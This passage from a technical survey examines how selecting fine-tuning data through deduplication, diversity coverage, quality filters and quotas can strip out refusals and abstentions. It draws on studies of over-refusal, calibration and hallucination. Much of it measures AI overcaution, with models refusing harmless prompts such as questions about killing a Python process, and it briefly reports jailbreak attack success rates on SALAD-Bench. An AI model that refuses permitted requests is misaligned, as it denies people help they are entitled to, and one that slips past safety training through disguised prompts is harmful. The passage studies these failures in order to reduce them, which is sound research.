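Zhang and colleagues also use a third category between refusing and complying, for responses that help with the safe reading of a request and avoid the harmful one. Their training set contains about 15,000 of these. Such responses are often better than refusals for ambiguous requests, but they are harder to find in a data pool because they are mostly ordinary help, with the caution in a sentence or two.

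### Why embeddings blur the boundary

"How do I kill a Python process?" shares most of its words with "How do I kill a person?" and its subject with "How do I stop a program that has frozen?" An embedding that mainly reflects subject places it near the question about the frozen program, but one that mainly reflects wording places it near the question about killing a person, even though one needs an answer and the other a refusal. In the earlier experiments with reversed instructions, embeddings often reflected wording more. Röttger and colleagues didn't measure the similarity of their pairs, so it is unknown how often this happens with *XSTest*.

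The Python question is one of the easier cases because computing and violence are very different subjects. "How do I steal a car in GTA 4?" and "How do I steal a car?" are harder to separate because they differ only in the name of a video game. If their vectors lie within the covering radius of each other, either example can represent both.

Random sampling breaks up such pairs too. When a developer draws 5% of the pool at random, both members of a pair survive only once in 400 times. But each member is equally likely to be kept, so over many pairs the word "steal" still appears with answers about as often as with refusals. A selection method that treats each pair as duplicates and keeps the example with the higher quality score can favour one side every time. If helpful answers score higher, it removes the refusal from every pair. If cautious responses score higher, it removes the harmless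 example from every pair, leaving the model with the pattern that Röttger and colleagues blame for over-refusal.

A chat model's own hidden states may separate these prompts better than a general text embedding does. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made a two-dimensional plot of the last layer's hidden state at each prompt's final token. Harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters, and the hard prompts from *OR-Bench* often lay near the border between them. This makes sense because a model trained to refuse has to represent the difference somehow. A base model without safety training may not represent it as clearly.

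### How a pipeline can lose refusals

A pipeline can lose refusals at several points. For most of these points, researchers have measured a condition that makes the loss likely, but not the loss itself.

| Cause of loss | What is known | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The vector covers only the prompt | Examples with the same prompt get the same vector, whatever the response | How many refusals a real subset loses |
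| Stock refusals look redundant | Safety responses reuse words and phrases more than ordinary ones | Deduplication removes most of them |
| Harmful and harmless prompts look like duplicates | Embeddings rate many reversed instructions as near-copies | Pairs like those in *XSTest* get similar ratings |
| A quality or length filter runs first | Some experiments dropped every example under 256 tokens | Many of the dropped examples were refusals |
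| The data budget goes elsewhere | A small pruned model that got no safety data refused only half of unsafe prompts | Larger, unpruned models would behave similarly |

Filters that act on particular phrases can also remove appropriate refusals. The Llama 3 report describes how Meta countered an overly apologetic tone by identifying overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and balancing the share of examples containing them. Many refusals open with those words, so a rule like this can reduce refusals unless it treats them separately. It can also catch examples that aren't refusals. When Röttger and colleagues tried detecting refusals by their opening words, the method counted GPT-4's reply to a question about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal, because the reply began by saying sorry about the pet.

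Choosing the examples that a model predicts worst, meaning those with the highest perplexity, could also remove stock refusals. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety responses had lower average perplexity than general ones under models from the Tülu 3 family, so a rule that prefers high perplexity would tend to pass over them. Perplexity varied a lot around these averages, though, and some safety responses were very hard to predict.

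### A worked case

Suppose a pool of 100,000 examples contains 600 refusals (all numbers here are invented). Of these, 450 use one of a few stock sentences, and the other 150 are individually worded. The developer embeds each prompt together with its response, then removes near-duplicates.

| | Before deduplication | After deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 450 | 5 |
| Other refusals | 150 | 150 |
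| All other examples | 99,400 | 99,400 |
| Refusals as a share of the pool | 0.60% | 0.16% |
| Refusals expected in a random 5,000 | 30 | 8 |

Although the developer included the response in the vector, which seemed right, the subset holds only about a quarter as many refusals, and there is about a 5% chance that it holds three or fewer. Deduplication would normally remove some of the other examples too, but it would have to remove about three quarters of them to bring the refusals' share back to 0.6%.

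Cutting 450 refusals to 5 is only plausible if the response mostly determines the vector, which can easily happen with short prompts. When a 20-token refusal follows a 12-token question, the refusal gets 63% of the weight in a plain average and 85% in one that gives later tokens more weight. After a long prompt, the same refusal would have much less influence on the vector, so more of the stock refusals would survive.

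Drawing one example from each of 5,000 equal clusters wouldn't necessarily help. As with the abstentions in the earlier example, each of the 155 remaining refusals would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of being selected, so we would expect to keep about eight.

Whether losing the other 445 refusals matters depends on their prompts. If the prompts repeat a few requests, five refusals may be enough. If the prompts are 445 different harmful requests, each one shows the model a different kind of prompt to decline, and selection discards that information because the responses happened to match.

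### How many refusals make a difference

The earliest useful numbers come from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), which added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca. Each safety example paired a question that a person had written to provoke a harmful answer with a safe response from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. Adding a few hundred, about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer. The evidence that larger amounts cause over-refusal comes from only 50 prompts from an early version of *XSTest*, so each refusal changed the rate by two percentage points. Later work has supported the finding, but the test is too small to show how much safety data is too much.

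*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* used a slightly larger version of the same safety data to ask which examples to add. Its researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus a small number of safety examples, chosen in several ways:

- **Random:** any safety examples.
- **Category coverage:** equal numbers from each category of harm, such as violence or fraud, as labelled by a language model.
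- **Refusals only:** equal numbers from each category, but only examples in which a harmful request meets a refusal.

A separate model then scored the responses to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). Without any safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

| Examples added | Random | Category coverage | Refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.07 ± 0.04 |
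| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.13 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.19 ± 0.14 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.04 |

With 150 examples, the confidence interval for random choice just overlaps the one for category coverage but not the one for refusals only. Coverage alone had almost no effect at 50 or 100 examples. The methods had nearly converged by 500 examples, and the gap was 0.04 at 1,000. Careful selection therefore matters mainly when there are very few safety examples, as tends to happen when selecting from a large pool.

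The number of examples matters much more than how they are chosen. Going from 50 to 250 random examples cut the score by 1.21, while the best of these methods improved on random choice by at most 0.29 at any size. In the worked case, 30 refusals in 5,000 is a share of 0.6%, equivalent to about 120 examples in this experiment and a score between 1.84 and 1.48. Eight refusals in 5,000 is equivalent to about 32 examples and a score above 2.16. These estimates assume that the effect depends on the share of refusals in the data. If it depends on the absolute number, neither 8 nor 30 would lower the score much.

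The scoring model may favour refusals. It is the type of model built for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, which warns that it often mistakes helpful answers for harmful ones because its training data contained only attempts to provoke harmful answers. However, a second test with a different judge gave the same order. On SALAD-Bench, which includes prompts disguised to get past a model's safety training, 27.4% of attacks succeeded after 150 random examples were added, 23.4% with category coverage and 20.4% with refusals only.

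It is harder to say how much category coverage contributes once the set contains only refusals, because the main comparison doesn't include random draws of refusals. The researchers tested those separately, in sets of 50, and they worked better than random draws of any other kind of behaviour. Typical refusals may be a poor choice. One method took the refusals closest to the average embedding of each category, and with 350 examples it scored 0.90, worse than the 0.75 for random choice. But that was a single run, and the same method did better than random choice with 50, 100 and 150 examples.

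According to the paper's abstract, adding only 0.05% more training data reduced harm by up to 41%. The 41% matches the result of adding 100 examples with another refusals-only method. Since 100 is 0.5% of 20,000, the abstract's 0.05% seems to be ten times too low.

How well refusals survive also depends on the starting model. With 50 random safety examples, Llama 3's base model scored 2.09 and its instruction-tuned version scored 1.28, apparently because the instruction-tuned version had already learned to refuse. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken that earlier training but does not always remove it.

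All of this work adds safety examples to a fixed set of ordinary ones. None of the experiments described here selects data from a mixed pool by coverage, trains a model on it and then measures refusals. The claim that diversity-based selection harms refusals is therefore still an inference from the finding that small numbers of refusals matter, though the arithmetic behind it is simple.

### Repetitive refusals

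Losing some stock refusals may be good. Liu and colleagues compared about 100,000 responses from each of three safety datasets with 100,000 ordinary responses from Tülu 3. They measured word entropy, which is higher when a text uses many words evenly, and the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

| Responses | Entropy | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 4.8% |
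| Tülu 3, safety part | 10.05 | 10.3% |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 15.2% |
| Tülu 3, ordinary part | 12.05 | 20.5% |

If the entropy is in bits, the WildJailbreak responses are about as varied as a text that uses 580 words equally often, compared with about 4,200 for the ordinary responses. The paper's abstract presents the WildJailbreak figures as describing safety data in general, and its introduction calls them averages over the three datasets. The actual averages are 10.11 and 10.1%. Safety responses are still more repetitive than ordinary ones, but the difference varies a lot between datasets. A threshold that removes most of WildJailbreak's refusals could keep almost all of WildGuardMix's.

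Liu and colleagues also trained models with different shares of safety data. Refusals of harmless *XSTest* prompts rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when it made up 40% of the training data. The 63% is hard to believe unless the model had learned to refuse before this training. The paper also labels the measure inconsistently, so the rise is more credible than the levels. The experiment varies the amount of safety data but not its repetitiveness, so it can't show which of them causes over-refusal.

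In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples. They kept the number of safety examples constant but rewrote the responses so that some contained a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), some contained only the reasons for refusing, and some contained both. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with requests after this fine-tuning. Lower figures are better on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, which are sets of harmful requests.

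| Safety responses in training | *XSTest*, safe prompts | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal alone | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons alone | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons in general terms | 66% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock sentence raised the share of harmless prompts that the model answered from 39% to 71% and slightly increased harmful compliance on one of the two tests. Moving the sentence from the beginning of the response to the end raised the share to 60%. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. Safety examples made up 20% of the training data, far more than in most pools, so the absolute rates of over-refusal are probably higher than a developer would normally see.

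Refusals therefore aren't interchangeable for selection. "Counterfeiting money is illegal and carries severe penalties" teaches the model what is wrong with the request. If the response is only "I can't help with that", the model may learn to associate the refusal with a particular word instead. A response that gives specific reasons also shares less text with other refusals, so it is more likely to survive deduplication. Removing stock refusals could improve a subset if enough explained refusals remain. In the worked case, the total falls to eight, which is too few.

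### Choosing prompts near the refusal boundary

Another approach is to look for prompts that a model is likely to refuse by mistake. Pan and colleagues did this with RASS, a method that uses the hidden states of the model they want to correct. It starts from harmful prompts, rewrites each into harmless ones, and chooses among the rewrites:

1. Collect a set of harmless prompts that several models refuse, and a set of harmful prompts.
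2. Compute the target model's hidden state for each prompt, and reduce it to a few dimensions.
3. Subtract the average of the harmful set from the average of the wrongly refused set. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction v.
4. Give every candidate a score, and keep the highest.

The score is the cosine of the angle between v and the candidate's shift away from the harmful prompt it came from:

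score = (h_candidate − h_harmful) · v / |h_candidate − h_harmful|

The formula measures the direction in which a candidate has moved, not how far, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the prompt is near the boundary. If v is (0.6, 0.8), a candidate that has moved by (4, 3) scores 0.96 and one that has moved by (5, 0) scores 0.6. A candidate that has moved by (30, 40) gets the maximum score of 1, even if that move puts it far from the boundary, among harmless prompts.

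The method found many prompts that models wrongly refuse. Llama 2 7B refused 6% of the unselected rewrites and 61% of the selected ones. The effect depended heavily on the model. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the refusal rate rose only from 1.6% to 2.1%.

Training on the selected prompts helped much less. Pan and colleagues compared the selected prompts with random ones from the same pool, using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The table shows refusal rates on harmless prompts.

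| Model and test | No extra training | Random prompts | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, *OR-Bench* hard prompts | 76.5% | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| Llama 2, Pan and colleagues' own test | 32.6% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5, *OR-Bench* hard prompts | 52.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Pan and colleagues' own test | 25.4% | 24.7% | 23.9% |

Selection beat random choice every time, but by 1.3 points at most. In the worst case, the model still refused most of the harmless prompts. The comparison doesn't include harmful prompts, so the gain could come from the model refusing slightly fewer prompts of every kind.

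This method concentrates the budget on one narrow region, which is nearly the opposite of aiming for coverage. That is reasonable when the developer knows which behaviour needs work. A subset chosen only to cover the pool would probably include few prompts from this region, because nearby harmful and ordinary examples can represent them.

### When the safety pool gets no data

The most direct evidence that appropriate refusals can be lost comes from a study that selected data by dividing a budget between labelled pools, without using embeddings. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from small language models, then fine-tuned the models briefly to recover the lost skills. They had a million tokens to divide between six pools of examples, for skills such as mathematics, function calling and safety. An automatic planner ran 21 short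 trials, predicted how much each skill would recover, and divided the budget to maximise the total predicted recovery.

The planner allocated nothing to the safety pool for Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had 7 of its 28 layers removed. Dhoka and colleagues tested the resulting model on 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts from *XSTest*. Their balanced score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of safe prompts answered.

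| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removing layers | 97% | 51% | 73% |
| After the planner's fine-tuning | 50% | 6% | 72% |

The model went from refusing nearly every unsafe request to refusing half of them, but the balanced score fell by only one point because the model also refused far fewer safe requests. A developer who looked only at this average would have concluded that safety had fully recovered without any safety data.

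Part of the loss came from removing layers, which had already cut refusals of unsafe prompts to between 29% and 51% across the four model families. The planner's fine-tuning failed to restore them. The planner probably made its choice because safety seemed to need little help. After layers were removed, Qwen kept 80% of its original balanced safety score, while its scores for function calling and mathematics fell to zero. But that safety score had dropped from 73% to 58%, and a model that refuses everything or nothing gets 50%.

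An equal split between the pools restored both the refusals and the original model's caution, and the recovered model refused 59% of safe prompts. A simpler rule, which gave each pool a share proportional to the decline in its skills, did better than both. The model then refused 9% of safe prompts and, judging by its balanced score, roughly two thirds of unsafe ones. Including some safety data clearly helped here, but adding more didn't always improve the results.

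These models are very small and are missing a quarter of their layers, and the safety responses came from a model that already refused too much. A full-size model that starts with its refusals intact would probably lose fewer of them. But an averaged score can hide the loss at any model size. When a selection method tunes its choices to such a score, the model can lose appropriate refusals while its over-refusals also fall, and the score will hardly change.

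## Whether calibrated uncertainty survives selection

Examples of uncertainty are harder to select well than refusals. One model may know a fact that another doesn't, so whether "I don't know" is the right answer depends on the model as well as the question, while whether to refuse a harmful request depends mostly on the request.

### Four forms of uncertainty

A model's uncertainty can appear in four ways. The examples here answer a question about when a bridge opened.

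| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | The model gives "1894" a probability of 60% |
| Stated confidence | "1894. I'm about 60% sure." |
| Hedging | "It probably opened in 1894." |
| Abstention | "I don't know when it opened." |

A developer can label and count the last three in training data, because they are part of the response text. Token-probability confidence is a property of the trained model, and any training example can change it, even one that expresses no doubt. A subset could therefore keep every hedge and abstention from the pool and still produce an overconfident model.

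The four forms can also be inconsistent within one model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Their internal states reflected whether a problem was solvable, but the models often failed to abstain when it wasn't.

Results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023), instruction tuning made Flan-PaLM's token probabilities less calibrated. Asking the model the same question several times and using the agreement between its answers as the confidence measure gave much better calibration on ambiguous questions. A developer who compares two subsets should therefore use the same measure for both.

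### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and conf_b is their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

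| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 20 | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| 60% to 80% | 30 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Above 80% | 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.115. The model is overconfident in its highest-confidence bin, which contains half of its answers.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is uninformative. The model in the table is right 67 times out of 100, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 67%, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help identify the wrong answers. The Brier score accounts for this by averaging the squared difference between each answer's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Assuming each answer has its bin's average confidence, the model in the table scores 0.216, slightly better than the 0.221 it would score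 by always giving 67%.

ECE is also noisy on small test sets. With 100 answers spread over these bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance, so a difference of a few hundredths between two subsets would be weak evidence of a real difference.

In recent studies, instruction tuning raised ECE for some models and lowered it for others. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and ECE by 13.1% (apparently percentage points). *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight such pairs on 500 requests to a voice assistant. Calibration got worse in five pairs and better in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066. Because tuning itself can change ECE in either direction,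 comparing a model trained on a selected subset with its base model reveals little about the effect of selection. A model trained on a random subset is a better baseline.

### Why abstention needs its own test

Suppose a model gives each of a set of answers a 30% probability of being right, and 30% of them are right. It is perfectly calibrated on those answers, but if it states them all as facts, 70% of them will give users false information. Expected calibration error (ECE) also can't cover questions that have no correct answer, because it needs one to compare with.

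Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. They count a response as abstention if it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty or points out what makes the question unanswerable, so hedging can count too. The questions fall into six groups:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
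- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal views.
- The context lacks a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine.
- It is unclear what the user is asking.

The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters in the Llama 3.1 family made almost no difference. Extra training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even though it made answers more accurate. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the recall figures are out of date, but the results are still a good reason not to infer abstention from accuracy.

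Kirichenko and colleagues' test of Tülu 3 is the most relevant to data selection, because several of the selection experiments above selected from Tülu 3. SFT improved recall in most groups but sharply lowered it on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail. They suggest that the training data may contain too few prompts of that kind. If so, even a subset that represented Tülu 3 perfectly would have the same weakness.

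Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because the models they tested rarely abstained when they should have answered. A developer who changes the share of abstentions in the training data can't assume this of the resulting model, and recall doesn't detect excessive abstention, since a model that says "I don't know" to everything has perfect recall. The test also uses a language model to identify abstentions. That model agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so differences of a few points between subsets may come from its errors.

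### Why covering the subjects isn't enough

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured which facts a model already knew. For each question, they prompted PaLM 2-S, a Google model that is now very old, with ten different sets of worked examples. With each set, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

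| Question | Correct answer | The model's most likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | Always right |
| What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | Sometimes right |
| Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | Never right, even in the random samples |

"I don't know" would be a good response to the last question and a bad one to the first, but nothing in their wording marks the difference. "Where is Paris located?" has the same form as the question about Benedict, and a text embedding may place them close together even though the model can answer only one. The right response also depends on the model. If a developer reuses "I don't know" responses written for an older model, they may train a newer one to give them to questions it can answer.

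Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that the placement of abstentions matters as well as their number. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three versions of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

1. Every question had its correct answer.
2. Questions unfamiliar to the model had "I don't know" as their response, and the rest had correct answers.
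3. The same number of questions had "I don't know" as their response, but regardless of whether the model knew the answers.

As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second said "I don't know" more often. The third abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, though its training data had as many abstentions as the second's. Counting the abstentions in a subset therefore can't show whether a model trained on it will learn when to abstain.

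As with refusals, the model's own hidden states may help. *SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) plotted the last layer's hidden states in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Questions about well-known facts were clearly separate from questions about invented authors and contracts. This case was fairly easy because the companies in the contracts had names made of random letters. Unfamiliar facts about real places would probably be harder to separate.

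### How quotas change the share of abstentions

Suppose a pool has 9,000 easy questions, 10% of them with abstentions as responses, and 1,000 hard questions, 70% of them with abstentions. Abstentions are then 1,600 of the 10,000 examples, or 16%. If easy and hard questions form separate clusters and the budget is 1,000, the quotas determine how many abstentions the subset contains:

| Quotas | Easy questions | Hard questions | Abstentions |
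|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 | 100 | 160 (16%) |
| Square-root | 750 | 250 | 250 (25%) |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 400 (40%) |

Equal quotas raise the share of abstentions from 16% to 40%, even though the developer may only have wanted to balance the subjects. The effect on the model depends on how well it can distinguish easy questions from hard ones. If it can't distinguish them at all, it will learn to abstain on 40% of questions. If it distinguishes them perfectly, it will learn to abstain on 10% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones under any of the quotas.

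A real model will be somewhere in between. Kang and colleagues propose that a model responds to unfamiliar questions with the mix of responses it saw for such questions in training. Suppose the model doesn't know the answers to 15% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones, and that all the abstentions are on these. Abstentions are then the response to 160 of 215 unfamiliar questions (74%) with proportional quotas, and 400 of 475 (84%) with equal quotas. If Kang and colleagues are right, equal quotas change behaviour on unfamiliar questions much less than you would expect from the overall rise in abstentions from 16% to 40%. The larger risk is that the model starts abstaining on questions it could answer.

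Weighting by quality can harm calibration more than quotas do, because it changes the share of abstentions within each cluster. If a quality score makes an abstention half as likely to be drawn as an ordinary answer, the share falls from 10% to about 5% among easy questions and from 70% to about 54% among hard ones. Even a model that distinguishes the clusters perfectly would then learn to abstain too rarely.

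### Unfamiliar facts and hallucination

Besides dropping abstentions, selection could make a model overconfident by choosing responses that contain facts the model doesn't know. Training on them may teach the model to produce facts without knowing them. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on sets of equal size that differed in how well the model already knew the facts. The table shows accuracy on new questions at the best stopping point (typically 5 to 10 passes over the data) and after 50 passes.

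| Facts in the training data | Best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |

The training and test questions covered different facts, so a fall in test accuracy means the model had become worse at using what it already knew. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones. At the best stopping point, it had learned few of the unfamiliar facts, and removing them from mixed data made almost no difference. Accuracy fell later, as the model learned the rest. Training only on the best-known facts also left the model worse at recalling facts it knew less reliably.

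Developers who fine-tune on a small subset sometimes use the compute they save for more passes over it. With a twentieth of the data and the same number of training steps, a model trains on each example 20 times as often. It may then learn unfamiliar facts that it would have barely learned from the full pool.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unfamiliar, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43.0% right at the best stopping point. The model trained to abstain answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Abstaining therefore reduced correct answers from 43% to 36% of the test and wrong answers from 57% to 22%. After 50 passes through the training data, the abstaining model still got 61.8% of the questions it answered right, while the ordinary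 model's accuracy had dropped to 38.8%.

Kang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to demonstrate the fallback to unfamiliar training examples. When the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were split evenly between B and C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards the same split. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) later reported that learning new facts made their answer words more likely even in unrelated contexts.

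### Whether outliers are unfamiliar facts

Farthest-first traversal picks isolated examples early, and facts about obscure people and places may be isolated. The traversal might therefore select more unfamiliar facts than random sampling and make hallucination worse, but none of the studies described here tested this directly.

A study of image classifiers gives some indirect evidence for the inference. *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared 11 methods for selecting training images. As expected, farthest-first traversal within each class selected images farther from the class's centre. Two methods that select the most difficult images did too, so difficult images also tended to be far from the centre. Unfamiliar facts are difficult for a language model to predict, so they could follow the same pattern. But Liu and Han took their distances from a classifier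 trained on the same images, and a general text embedding contains much less information about what is difficult for a particular language model.

The questions Gekhman and colleagues used suggest the opposite. They covered just 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is or who founded something, and PaLM 2-S never gave the right answer to 36% of them. Unfamiliar facts can therefore be common in a dense region of similar questions, where the traversal picks relatively few examples. Choosing the responses that a model predicts worst seems more likely to collect unfamiliar facts than choosing by distance.

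Even if the inference is right, the effect may be small. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a line to their results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Both quantities are shares of the training set. If the traversal doubled the share of unfamiliar facts from 10% to 20% and the model learned every example, accuracy would fall by 0.1 × (7.3 + 8.3), or about 1.6 points. This estimate is rough because it comes from one model answering short factual questions. A developer could test the inference without fine-tuning by sampling answers from the model and comparing the share of unfamiliar facts in a traversal subset with the share in a random one.

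### How ordinary fine-tuning erodes abstention

A chat model that is already good at abstaining from questions it can't answer may stop abstaining after further fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned two such models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, on facts that were new to them. The three datasets covered invented contracts (400 questions), invented authors (4,000 questions) and news from the first half of 2025. They then asked the models 187 questions about things that don't exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport. Both models had abstained on such topics before fine-tuning, although the paper gives no score for this.

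The table shows how often human judges found that the fine-tuned models properly admitted ignorance, with Llama first and Qwen second.

| Training method | Contracts | Authors | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| LoRA | 0% / 5% | 13% / 15% | 0% / 6% |
| R-tuning | 1% / 5% | 2% / 19% | 0% / 7% |
| Replay | 81% / 64% | 49% / 73% | 65% / 78% |
| SEAT | 95% / 100% | 98% / 99% | 98% / 100% |

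R-tuning adds an expression of uncertainty to training answers that the model didn't already know. Replay mixes in questions that the model should decline to answer. SEAT, Shen and colleagues' method, trains only a fifth of the parameters. It also copies each training question with an invented name in it, and penalises the model if its predictions on the copy differ from the original model's.

The zeros for ordinary fine-tuning come from a setup close to a worst case. The training data contained only new facts and no abstentions, and the models learned it almost word for word. A varied SFT subset would probably do less damage. The judges were also strict, and gave a bare "I don't know" zero because it didn't refer to what the question had asked about.

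The replay results are the most relevant to selection. When the training data included some abstentions, both models kept much of their tendency to abstain, though far from all of it. A developer therefore shouldn't drop abstentions from a subset just because the starting model already abstains. SEAT preserved the tendency without any examples of abstention, so changing the training method can partly make up for missing examples. It also recalled 99.1% of well-known facts correctly, so it wasn't abstaining on everything.

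### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Safety refusals and admissions of ignorance often use similar words, so a developer might hope that keeping one kind in the subset preserves the other. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the internal mechanisms behind the two in six models. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one asked for something the model couldn't know, one asked for something harmful or private, and the other two were close variants it should answer.

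The direction for each kind of refusal is the average hidden state on the refused prompts minus the average on the answerable variants. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, so the two kinds of refusal have much in common.

They then trained simple classifiers on the hidden states to distinguish refused prompts from their answerable variants. Classifiers trained on safety refusals were right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts. Classifiers trained on knowledge refusals were right on only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal differed most clearly in the last layers, where knowledge refusals were associated with words about what is currently available, and safety refusals with words about law and privacy.

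These results suggest that safety refusals in a subset might help preserve abstention, but abstentions would do much less to preserve safety refusals. This is only a hypothesis, because even if a classifier works on both kinds of prompt, training a model on one kind may not teach it how to respond to the other. Son and colleagues also kept only prompt sets on which all six models behaved as intended, which excludes borderline cases. Until someone tests the hypothesis by training on subsets, it is safer to label and count refusals and abstentions as separate behaviours.

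The order of training also mattered. Models fine-tuned on safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second lost general ability and answered fewer knowledge questions correctly. The reverse order largely avoided this. SFT usually mixes all its examples together, so this finding doesn't directly give a rule for choosing a subset.

### Calibration after subset selection

A brief search found no study that measures calibration or abstention in a language model fine-tuned on data selected for diversity, though one may exist. The closest result comes from quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Some quantization methods run a small set of texts through the model to decide how to round its parameters. Researchers call these texts "calibration data", but they have nothing to do with calibrated confidence.

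In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of calibration texts affects which questions a model treats as answerable. They quantized eight models and compared each with its original on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage.

| Texts used for quantization | Same decision as the original | Change in share judged answerable |
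|---|---|---|
| Three quarters high-doubt examples, one quarter general text | 85.0% | 10.0 points |
| K-center on the model's activations | 83.6% | 12.6 points |
| Random questions | 82.7% | 13.5 points |
| High-doubt examples only | 80.8% | 16.6 points |
| Wikipedia text | 74.5% | 22.7 points |

High-doubt examples are those where the original model's two most likely options had nearly equal probabilities. On SQuAD 2.0, k-center did slightly better than random questions, and selecting directly for doubt did somewhat better than k-center. On six other tests, where every question was answerable, k-center matched the original model 83.5% of the time and random task examples matched it 83.6% of the time. Diversity therefore did little or nothing for these decisions.

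Even that advantage may be partly noise, because agreement peaks sharply at one ratio and is much lower on both sides. It was only 81.4% when half the examples were high-doubt instead of three quarters, and 81.0% when none were. Quantization also changes a model much less than fine-tuning does, so these numbers are weak evidence for the size of the effect in SFT.

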